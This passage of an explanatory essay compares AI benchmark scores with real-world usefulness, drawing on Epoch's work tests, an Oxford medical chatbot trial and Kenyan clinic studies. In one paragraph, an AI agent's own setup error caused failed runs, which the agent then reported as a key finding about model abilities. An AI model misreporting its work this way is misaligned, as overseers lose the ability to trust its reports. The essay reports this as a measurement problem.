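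The 17-point gap is imprecise. If the difference between two models varied by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. The graders also applied one organisation's standards, including its preferences about charts. The result does show that a broad average can hide a large difference in usefulness, but it doesn't show that a medical benchmark and a general one would have missed the gap, because the index isn't a paired suite.

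### Work in several steps

A score of 82% may overstate the share of the work that Epoch could use as it stands. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently. Its average score is 95%, but only 36% of its attempts meet every requirement. Someone has to find and fix the faults in each of the other attempts, which may take nearly as long as doing the task.

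Mistakes in long tasks can also affect later steps. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who saw only the final write-up could easily have credited it with a clear and interesting result.

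The November models had related weaknesses. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that models may be unreliable at checking their own work.

But these models can do some real work. Two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would, and Epoch now partly automates the chart-making step it dropped from the test. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI's research arm, covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. It measures the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models in July 2026 completed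 substantially more projects than their predecessors. Benchmark scores and performance on real work have therefore risen together over longer periods, but small score differences between models of the same generation are a much weaker guide to performance on real work.

### When the user has to supply the facts

Epoch gave its models the context that a new employee would need, but patients often don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

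Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

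The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table gives percentages.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

In their final answers, participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

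The models helped participants less than they could have for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often when they had to rely on what participants told them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left necessary information out of their first message, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Second, participants often didn't use good suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

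The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. On a benchmark with only one version of that message, the model could get full marks or none, depending on the wording.

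### Would a better benchmark have predicted this?

The researchers checked whether either of two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. One used 236 MedQA exam questions on the same medical conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The other test replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too consistently. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and didn't predict at all which scenarios people would find hard when naming conditions.

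Neither test is a rubric benchmark. HealthBench didn't exist when the trial collected its data, from August to October 2024. It might have predicted the results better than MedQA, because its criteria can reward a model for asking about missing symptoms. But nobody answers the model's question on HealthBench, so the score can't measure whether the user would have understood it, given a useful reply or followed the advice.

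The trial's participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might panic. Naming any one relevant condition counted as success, so if the models gave longer lists when working alone, that would explain some of their advantage. All three models are old, too. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether people using them would do better.

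A language model that does well alone doesn't necessarily help the people who use it, even if they have medical training. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well alone.

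### The same model in a clinic

GPT-4o, one of the three models that failed to help the public, seems to have helped clinicians in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan primary care company. About half of the 106 clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool that checks the patient's record during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious concern that the clinician must read before continuing.

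Independent physicians then reviewed the visit records for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (%) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32 | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10 | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16 | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13 | 13.9 |

Based on these figures, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. A clinic with fewer errors might benefit less because it would have less room to improve.

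The way Penda used the model probably explains much of the contrast with Oxford. A trained person examined the patient and recorded the facts, and missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Clinicians also didn't have to think of a question. When an earlier version required them to ask, they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The timing of the tool's checks also mattered. In early tests, the tool ran when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable about changing it, so Penda moved the check to the moment they finished each part of the record. Penda also valued quick replies more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models. Rubric benchmarks usually don't measure speed, so a model that was worse for this clinic could have scored higher.

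The study is encouraging but not conclusive. Employees of Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County wrote it, so some of them had an interest in a good result. Because the reviewers judged care from written records, a tool that prompts clinicians to complete the record could make care look better than it was. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most.

Korom and colleagues also used language models to review the visits. GPT-4.1's reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews, so a developer that relied only on GPT-4.1 would have reported a considerably larger benefit. GPT-4.1 may have rated decisions that followed the tool's advice too highly, since OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool, or it may have detected real improvements that the physicians missed.

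### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Fewer errors in the records did not clearly make patients better. In Penda's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patients' outcomes more rigorously. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinicians worked with or without a language model's help. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no difference. The reviewers found no sign that the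 tool had caused harm.

This is consistent with Penda's result. Many patients recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so a large fall in errors may produce only a small fall in treatment failures, and a small fall is hard to detect when failures are rare. If a tool cut failures by 16%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group.

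A criterion such as "recommends the right antibiotic" can't measure whether the patient could afford the drug, took it or would have recovered without it. Rubric scores are therefore an even less direct measure of patients' health than Penda's error counts.

### Claims that need users

None of these studies undermines a claim that training on general requests improved a model's answers to a fixed set of medical questions, because that claim is only about the answers. The Oxford results support the narrower claim that a model has medical knowledge, since all three models could nearly always name a relevant condition when given the full scenario.

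GPT-4o helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the public in the UK, which weakens the claim that a model with good benchmark scores will help the people who use it. Its scores can't explain the difference because they don't reflect who supplies the facts and who acts on the advice. This is a practical example of the construct validity problem. The Epoch results also weaken the claim that two models with similar overall scores are interchangeable at work.

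A modest user test costs less than many expert benchmarks. If 43% of people choose the right level of care without a chatbot, detecting a rise to 53% with one would take about 390 people per group, each given one scenario. At the Oxford trial's rate of £2.25 per participant, paying both groups would cost about £1,750, plus recruitment fees and doctors' time to write the scenarios. By comparison, a single ResearchRubrics prompt took about 28 hours of skilled work. Such a test could reveal that users don't understand the advice or don't follow it, but it wouldn't show whether patients recover.
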